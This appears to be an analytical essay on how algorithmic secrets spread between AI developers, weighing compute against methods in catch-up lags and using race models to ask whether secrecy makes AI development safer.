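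The jury had to decide what Ding took and whom he meant to benefit, not whether anyone used the files successfully. The case did not show that a Chinese developer built a working system from them.

Legally hiring staff from rivals may help leading companies more than those behind them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Companies with more money for chips usually also have more for salaries, so know-how can move towards the companies that are already ahead.

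### What employees know that outsiders don't

Buck and Anders argue that AI companies have fewer secrets worth knowing, and so fewer for departing employees to pass on, than one might expect. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they ask how far into the future a well-connected outside researcher would need to see for that foresight to be as useful as a job at a leading company. Buck guesses two and a half months, which is close to the median answer of the company employees he has asked.

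They rank algorithms and architecture as the least important part of that small advantage, behind knowledge of safety methods and of models' capabilities. They argue that closed developers probably have few decisive secrets, because open-weight models trail closed ones only modestly despite less compute and worse data. They concede that distillation weakens this argument, because training on a rival's answers can make a model look better than its developer's own algorithms would.

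Buck and Anders do list some secrets that mattered. They say staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If so, the paper mostly helped people outside the leading companies. OpenAI was also secretive about training models to reason, though Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew how.

Their estimate measures how much inside information helps someone trying to make AI safe, not how much it would help a rival. For example, they consider training settings and data mixtures unimportant for understanding whether an AI system can be trusted, but a rival would want those details. ByteDance's researchers spent part of early 2025 rediscovering settings that DeepSeek had left out of its R1 paper.

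The estimate also covers only information, not skill. An engineer who knows no secret ideas may still be able to rescue a failing training run, which would help explain why companies pay so much for people when the secrets seem modest. The essay is better evidence that few big ideas stay inside one company for long than that a follower gains little by hiring a rival's staff.

### Why some insights leak

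Buck writes that researchers at leading companies occasionally tell him things, unprompted, that seem like leaks of important commercial secrets. For a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop where 20 specialists in AI and security rated how feasible 44 ways of obtaining a secret would be for different attackers. The specialists' top concerns were spying and careless talk, ahead of hacking. Software can't prevent employees from giving away a secret in a conference talk or a chat at a party.

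The study identifies four properties that affect how easily an insight gets out:

- Size: a person can remember a short idea, but has to copy a complicated system.
- Access: every additional employee who needs an insight to do their job is another person who might reveal it.
- Medium: an insight may exist in code, documents, slides or people's memories, and each needs a different kind of protection.
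- Observability: customers can see some insights at work in the product, while others leave no visible trace.

Two more properties determine how much anyone would want an insight. Transferability is how well it works in other models and on other hardware. Shelf life is the time until somebody else finds it or something better replaces it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind the transformer was enormously valuable, yet one researcher could have explained it to another over the phone. DeepSeek's unusually high clipping limit for R1 was a single number, 10. Secrets this short are often the hardest for a company to keep, and it may never learn that one has leaked. Ding, by contrast, copied thousands of pages because Google's computing systems were too complicated to memorize, and the copying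 left a trail for prosecutors.

### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five security levels for insights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Every level also includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker | What it asks of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic computer security |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Staff training, exit procedures, and sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
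| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a dishonest employee | Formal classification, separate compartments for different secrets, and monitoring of staff |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operation: 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, joint access to the most sensitive work, and limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation: 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, vetted staff, and no remote work on protected insights |

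The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which most leading developers may already meet. Even these levels would prevent many attacks, because some of the weaknesses that the experts judged any attacker could exploit come from ordinary mistakes such as exposed passwords. But they are based on expert judgments about attackers' resources and the measures needed to counter them, and nobody has tested the levels against real spies.

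Compartments are the main defence from level 3 upwards. Each employee knows only some of the company's secrets, so a spy or a departing engineer can take only those. Companies that use AI tools internally face a new problem, because an assistant that can read the whole codebase may show one team another team's secrets.

### What the top levels would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the drawbacks of levels 4 and 5 mainly as restrictions on how people work. At level 4, researchers could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They would have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review, and take mandatory holidays so that irregularities could come to light while they were away. The company would also have to give up coding assistants that run on outside computers, which would be a serious loss for most companies but a modest one for a developer that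 can run its own models in-house.

RAND's Level 5 would turn the most sensitive part of the company into something like a secret weapons laboratory. Staff would work only at secure sites, where they might also live, and would accept limits on travel. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The company would need separate suppliers for different compartments and might need government help to vet staff. Security would take priority even when a critical system broke down. Even with these measures, RAND claims only that the system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

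The rule against belonging to two compartments would be particularly damaging, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. For example, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on small models but worked on large ones. If the people training the models to reason had not known about the larger models under development, they might have concluded that the method was useless.

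The restrictions could also make it harder to keep staff. A researcher who can't travel, publish or work from home has good reason to take a job at a rival, and would bring some know-how along no matter how well the company guards its files.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the highest security levels are worthwhile. Most of those from the intelligence world considered elaborate physical protection essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money. They agreed more about the benefits and costs than about how to weigh them. A company can use different levels for different assets. In RAND's example, an organisation protects its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

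The buildings and vetting for level 5 can take years to arrange, and some insights are valuable for only weeks. A company could not build such a site in time to protect an insight it already has. Building one makes sense only if the company expects to keep producing, under level 5 restrictions, secrets that rivals could not soon discover for themselves.

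## The cases compared: how much publication, know-how and compute each explain

Each lag in this table runs from the leader's announcement or paper to the follower's release, except Gopher's, which runs to the date DeepMind finished the model.

| Leader's system | What was public | Follower | Lag | Follower's compute | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Method, smaller versions | Two Brown students | 6 months | About $50,000 a run, donated | Access to chips |
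| GPT-3 (2020) | Method and settings | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | More than GPT-3's, for a larger model | Seeing that scale was worth the money |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Method and settings | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | $1.7 million for the final run | A late start, then chips and experienced engineers |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Five-point outline | RoseTTAFold | 7.5 months, and 10 points short | About half | Missing design details |
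| GPT-4 (2023) | Scores, almost no method | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 months | About a sixth for its successor, V3 | Chips, and practice with large runs |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Paper with pseudocode | Boltz-1 | 6 months | About a quarter | Time to build and train |
| o1 (2024) | Scores and a hint | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Perhaps a tenth | A strong base model |
| R1 (2025) | Paper and weights | ByteDance and Tsinghua's DAPO | 2 months, on one maths test | Started from a free Alibaba model | Undisclosed settings |
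| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Test results | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 16 days | Undisclosed | None: parallel work |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Test results | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro | At most 7 months, if either matches it | Undisclosed | Probably chips, and training for long tasks |

Eight of the ten followers arrived within eight months, and several used a fraction of the leader's compute. The lags don't match how much the leader published. Meta took longest even though it had GPT-3's method and settings, while OpenAI was quickest with only test results from Anthropic. Meta started late, and OpenAI must already have nearly finished its model.

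The effect of publication is easier to see among followers of similar strength. Academic protein researchers who had an outline of the method scored ten points below the original system, while others who had the full paper matched it. Small groups mostly waited for DeepSeek's paper before building reasoning models, by which time large companies had already started work based on OpenAI's hint.

The table makes catching up look easier than it is, because it leaves out groups that tried and failed. EleutherAI, for example, ran short of chips and stopped well below GPT-3's size. Ten cases are also too few to separate the contribution of chips from that of ideas, which would take data on many models, because a follower usually has more of both than it had a year earlier.

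### An MIT study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They looked up each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and calculated its training compute from its parameters and tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

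ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50% and keeps rising as the score approaches 100%. The period effect is how much developers in general improved over time at the same compute, which the researchers call shared algorithmic progress. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is how much better one company's models do than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder is specific to a single model.

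On these figures, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The same slope converts the other effects into compute:

compute multiple = 10^(effect / 0.79)

The period effect for mid-2024 to early 2025 was 0.69, so a model from those months did as well as one from 2022–23 with about 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are almost 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little above the long-run trend. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so all of the gain had occurred by then. Either general progress stalled after mid-2024 or developers put their effort into reasoning models, which the study leaves out.

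To see what drives the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a related calculation, in which 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's are attributed to compute.

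Methods matter much more further down the scale. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold during the study, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

### What a developer effect can hide

The study measures each developer's effect relative to small developers, and the effects vary widely. DeepSeek's is equivalent to using 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's to using 60.5 times as much. The conversion formula gives about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, the companies whose secrets matter most here, but these estimates are the least informative because they rest on very few models. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency.

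A large developer effect can have causes other than a secret method. Mertens and colleagues list better data, engineering skill and distillation from teacher models among the possible causes. Nvidia's Minitron 4B sets their 50-fold record. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, so its total leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. A company that trained on questions resembling the test would also look efficient.

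The period effect is ambiguous too. It measures only how much models in general improved. Developers may have read the same papers, hired each other's staff, trained on each other's outputs or made the same discoveries separately. Because each developer has a single effect for the whole period, a secret that gets out after six months counts mostly as shared progress, and one that a company finds halfway through the study counts partly toward the remainder.

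All the data is at least 20 months old. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. They report that frontier progress appears to depend less on compute when these models are included, although compute remains the largest factor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Training most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also attributed recent gains mainly to algorithmic progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he expected the disclosure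 to weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their figures.

Anthropic knows its own compute, which outsiders have to guess, but it has shown the public little of the evidence. In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks such information is useful to rivals.

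Some of the figures Kaplan did publish support part of his claim. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out pretraining loss, where lower is better, beside scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI pretrained a much larger model to make GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Reasoning training added more than 15 points in o1, which had the same loss as GPT-4o, and 22 in o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also improved with nearly the same loss, though by less, scoring 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI used extra compute to train o1 and o3 to reason, so a better algorithm doesn't explain all of their advantage. Still, the MIT study excludes o1 and treats GPT-4.5 as the frontier, so its comparison leaves out one of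 the period's biggest algorithmic advances.

OpenAI's loss figures for its own models cover a longer period. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

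Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the first rate but takes one year at the second.

Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss requires multiplying compute, so the curve should flatten. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, a slope 7.1 times as steep would require it to grow about 137-fold a year (2^7.1). OpenAI must have changed something, but its record doesn't include the compute used for each model, so METR can't tell whether the change was better methods, better data or a sudden increase in chips.

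gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it was some of each. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that followed in March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. On this account the company applied a backlog of ideas all at once and then used chips it could have used earlier. The average pace of discovery would be much less dramatic than the bend suggests.

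The bend may also exaggerate the change in what models can do. General capability indexes show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

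### What each account makes a secret worth

If the MIT study still describes the frontier, keeping a method secret is worth little there. A rival that missed all the shared progress of the study period could have made up for it with 7.5 times the compute, while the compute used for the best models grew by an estimated factor of nearly 5,000. Withholding a method would mainly affect developers trying to reach an older level of capability with less compute, because methods account for most of the progress below the frontier.

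If Kaplan is right, unpublished methods make up a larger part of a company's lead, and their value depends on how quickly methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A company whose methods are some months ahead of a rival's then has an advantage equal to

6^(months ahead / 12)

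A two-month lead is equivalent to having 1.3 times the compute, a six-month lead 2.4 times and a one-year lead 6 times. A wealthy competitor could buy 2.4 times as many chips, but a university or a company under export controls probably could not. Even on Kaplan's account, then, secrecy gives the richest developers a large advantage over one another only if it lasts for most of a year.

Smaller training runs also let more organisations use a published method. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries about proposals for international agreements that would make algorithmic progress public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough too. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic said only that "most" of its models were below that figure, and that the most capable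 ones, Mythos and Fable, may be above it. Whether unmonitored clusters would be enough depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

### How far the two accounts can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement probably comes from bad data. The MIT researchers had no official figures for the largest closed models and relied on one website's estimates. They put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, about 190 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Their own results suggest this is too high. The −1.3 in the table means GPT-4.5 scored as though it had used about a forty-fourth of that compute, after allowing for a smaller shortfall or surplus in Llama 2. OpenAI may have trained the model inefficiently, but an inflated estimate would produce the same result.

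If the whole −1.3 is an error in the compute estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. More compute then contributes 1.6 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, while shared progress and the developer effect together still contribute 1.0. Compute would explain about 60% of the improvement and methods about 40%. Even with this extreme correction, compute explains more than methods do for models that don't reason. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute was estimated and again found compute the dominant factor, though that analysis leaves out most of the closed frontier models.

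The two accounts also cover different compute. The study counts only the operations used to train one model, but a developer also needs chips for experiments. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 70 such runs. Much of that money goes to serving customers, but the rest could pay for many experiments.

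Researchers need those experiments to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff, four times the research compute speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research work. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

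In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model spending on compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows that progress. Their evidence is that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete have both grown at steady rates since 2019. Two steady trends can't show that one causes the other, so the model mostly assumes the link rather than testing it.

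Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with algorithms accounting for most of the recent gains, since chips can determine who finds those algorithms. A rival that learns a method for free doesn't have to pay for the experiments behind it, which in AI may cost much more than applying the result. That makes publication more valuable to followers than the MIT figures imply, provided they already have enough chips and a good enough model to apply the method.

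### Know-how and data

The same MIT data suggest that models built with the same written methods can still differ widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same company differ in efficiency nearly as much as companies differ from each other. After allowing for developer, date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Employees of one company presumably have access to many of the same methods. Some of the variation comes from specialised models that do badly on a general test, but part of it is probably due to skill and luck in carrying out training runs.

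Reasoning models may show how long it takes to master a method, rather than just get a first version working. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, commenting on Epoch AI's capability index, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up then because it benefited from large-scale reasoning training about a year later than OpenAI, though many people credit AI coding assistants.

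If so, Anthropic's 5.4-month lag in releasing a reasoning model badly understates how long the method took to spread. The basic idea could spread between companies in weeks even if the ability to use it at full scale took a year. The data are sparse and the coding explanation is also plausible, so this is a possibility to keep in mind when reading the shorter lags in the table.

Data is another input that papers transmit poorly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of publicly available recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. The makers of these collections released the text itself, but leading companies describe their data only in general terms, if at all, so a follower that reads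 their papers may get the smaller part of the gain. However, the experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a large modern run, and many design improvements do little at that size.

### Methods that pay only at large scale

The transformer is the best-known example of a method whose benefit grows with scale. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on Hans Gundlach and colleagues' *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), says the switch made a huge difference and that the advantage widens as models grow. It also highlights DeepMind's Chinchilla finding, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text.

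DeepMind's loss formula shows why the second correction is worth more to bigger developers. Take a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, and suppose that the old and new rules agree at that size. As compute grows, the old rule puts too much of it into parameters, and the mistake compounds:

| Compute, relative to the small model | Compute saved by the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1 time | 0% |
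| 10 times | about 16% |
| 1,000 times | about 70% |

A university at the first or second level could gain almost nothing from reading the paper, while a company at the third level could use it to reach the same loss with less than a third of the compute.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at XLab, a University of Chicago group, distinguish compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large training runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. In their experiments with small models, the compute-independent methods together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain, while the compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse. Keeping a compute-independent method secret would therefore deprive small groups, as well as large ones, of a real benefit.

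The MIT study shows a hint of the same pattern. Its main equation assigns one period effect to models of every size, so it may count gains from methods suited to large models as gains from compute. The appendix also reports separate fits for the smaller and larger halves of major developers' models. Applying the conversion formula to these fits gives a shared gain of only 1.7-fold for the smaller models and about 50-fold for the larger ones. The contrast is suggestive at best, because each half has just 61 models, the first figure is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, and much of the compute data behind the second is guesswork.

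Davidson illustrates, again with invented numbers, how the benefit of new algorithms varies with a developer's compute. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next, using new algorithms. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new ones are worth 3.3 times the compute at the larger size. At the smaller size they are worth 2.5 times. A rival with a third of the leader's compute would therefore still get most of the benefit from a paper, while groups training at a thousandth of the scale or less would miss out.

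Publishing such a method helps the few companies already close to the leader most. They are also the most likely to find it on their own, because they run experiments at the scale where it starts to work.

### A tenfold gap in compute

Epoch AI concludes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that copying helps followers considerably but probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Distillation alone may reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but achieving that reduction takes time, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile.

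How much time depends on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If it falls by the same factor every year, a follower with a tenth of the compute reaches the leader's present level after

12 × log(10) / log(yearly factor) months

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis for the estimate | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023 | 25 months |
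| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI's lower figure | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher figure | 7 months |

The last two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracked the least compute any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level, and counted improvements made after pretraining. One reader objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 largely determined the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. Without those two, the reader expected a rate close to the older estimates.

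That objection matters less for judging followers than for judging the pace of discovery. A follower chasing a wasteful leader can catch up with relatively little compute. For a follower chasing a leader as efficient as Anthropic says it is, the slower rates are probably a better guide.

The waits also assume that the follower gets each improvement as soon as anyone has it. Secrecy would lengthen them, and distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, is one way around it. The best open-weight models have recently trailed by three to eight months, close to the shortest waits in the table. Either their developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, at least for the training runs that matter, or distillation has let them improve faster than they could have alone.

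In the model Tadepalli uses, a company with equally good staff and a tenth of the leader's research compute would, without copying, progress at about 35% (0.1^0.45) of the leader's speed. It can stay a fairly steady distance behind as long as it can learn from the leader's work. To overtake, it would need many more chips or a run of discoveries that the leader had missed.

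## What leaks and secrecy do to a race between developers

A developer with rivals close behind has a reason to release a model before checking properly that it is safe. Rivals who learn from the leader's work stay closer, so secrecy might make a race safer by giving the leader more time for safety checks. Formal models of technology races support this argument for secrecy about methods, though not in every case. Their results are more mixed for secrecy about progress, which can make developers more careful or more reckless.

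### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

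The team with the highest score builds the AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

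- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose s = µ / (en). Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning, but makes the AI more dangerous in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. At this level the two effects balance.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1). Weak teams take the biggest risks.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = lead / e, where the lead is its capability minus that of the second team.

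Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. The last formula comes from working out when the second team would try to overtake. To win, it must set its safety below the leader's level, s, by more than the lead, which gives it a payoff of about s − lead. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s. The two payoffs are equal when s = lead / e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

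Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. The formulas reduce to complete safety if nobody knows anything, c / 2 if each team knows its own capability, and the lead itself if everyone knows both. The chance of disaster is then:

| Capabilities | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 70% |

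Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is:

- nobody knows anything: 1 − µ / (en), or 0 if µ is at least en
- each knows its own: (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least en − e + 1, and otherwise 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))
- everyone knows everything: 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ), without the last term if µ is less than e

For the two teams above, these give 0, 1/3 and 5/12. The same formulas show what happens with more teams or less enmity, still with µ = 2:

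| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

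The most surprising result, that a race is safest when developers don't know even their own capabilities, is also the hardest to apply. Armstrong and his co-authors argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its models every week and can forecast the results of larger training runs knows much more about its own capabilities.

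### Hiding methods and hiding progress

The teams' capabilities are fixed in this model, so it leaves out publication, but an example shows what publication would do. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the follower 0.7, and both teams know these values. The lead is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If the leader publishes a method that raises the follower's capability to 1.2, the lead falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

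Hiding progress leaves both capabilities as they are and changes what the teams believe. If each knows only its own capability, the leader takes a 25% risk whatever the follower can do. Secrecy about progress therefore cuts the risk from 70% to 25% when the follower is close, but raises it from 20% to 25% when the follower is far behind. A leader that is well ahead does better to show it. (The 25% assumes that the teams still think a rival could be anywhere between 0 and 2. If they knew that a good method had spread, they would expect stronger rivals and probably take more risk.)

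Developers often hide their methods and advertise their progress, as OpenAI did with o1. A company can hide its progress only while it keeps the model in-house, because customers can test any model on sale. Advertising progress also reveals something about methods, since rivals who learn that an approach works have a better idea of what to try.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this too strong, because research involves luck. They studied races between two states and gave the weaker one a chance:

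probability that A wins = exp(m × A's score) / (exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach Armstrong's.

When capabilities are public knowledge, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are level cut corners to get ahead. In a decisive race between bitter rivals, the second effect is stronger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong that public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little, so even level rivals are careful when they can see each other's capabilities. In their main example, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only if the decisiveness m is above about 6,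 the point at which a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the finish. This conflicts with any general rule that developers should hide their progress. They also find that races become more dangerous when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each side then benefits less from its own caution. That scenario is closer to AI, where the second and third developers also release their models.

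The historical evidence that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer is weaker than their mathematics. They cite the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a case of hidden capabilities causing a dangerous race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without ever showing proof, that factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built 40 missiles before it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat continued open publication on fission in the early years as a sign that an uncertain race is a relaxed one. But American physicists began holding back papers around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb still ranged from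 one pound to 44 tons.

Leads in the AI race have not been very decisive so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held the lead since 2023, and falling a few months behind has not put any of them out of business. If that is right, the case for hiding progress is currently weak. It would be stronger if AI systems sped up research so much that a small lead kept growing.

A longer lead isn't always safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a follower that is only moderately hostile holds off using a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this research as finding that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are bitter enemies, which suggests that a leader who hides its methods from such an enemy might provoke it into taking that risk.

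### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), made the best-known case that publishing methods could be dangerous in the long run. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them reach the frontier together. He expected openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI progress, and he thought its effect on how close the race is mattered more.

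Bostrom argued that close competition prevents the leader from pausing for safety work. Some of that work may be possible only once a system is nearly finished, and if it takes six months, a leader less than six months ahead must skip it or let somebody else go first. Close competition also prevents the leader from accepting a handicap, such as a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

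More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be careless. If each has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

He saw benefits in openness too. Outsiders can help with safety, perhaps more than with performance, because a developer can fool itself more easily about how safe its system is than about how well it works. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason to rush. In Armstrong's terms, sharing lowers enmity but shortens the lead. The leader's safety depends on lead / e, where e is enmity, so if publication halves both, the leader's safety stays the same.

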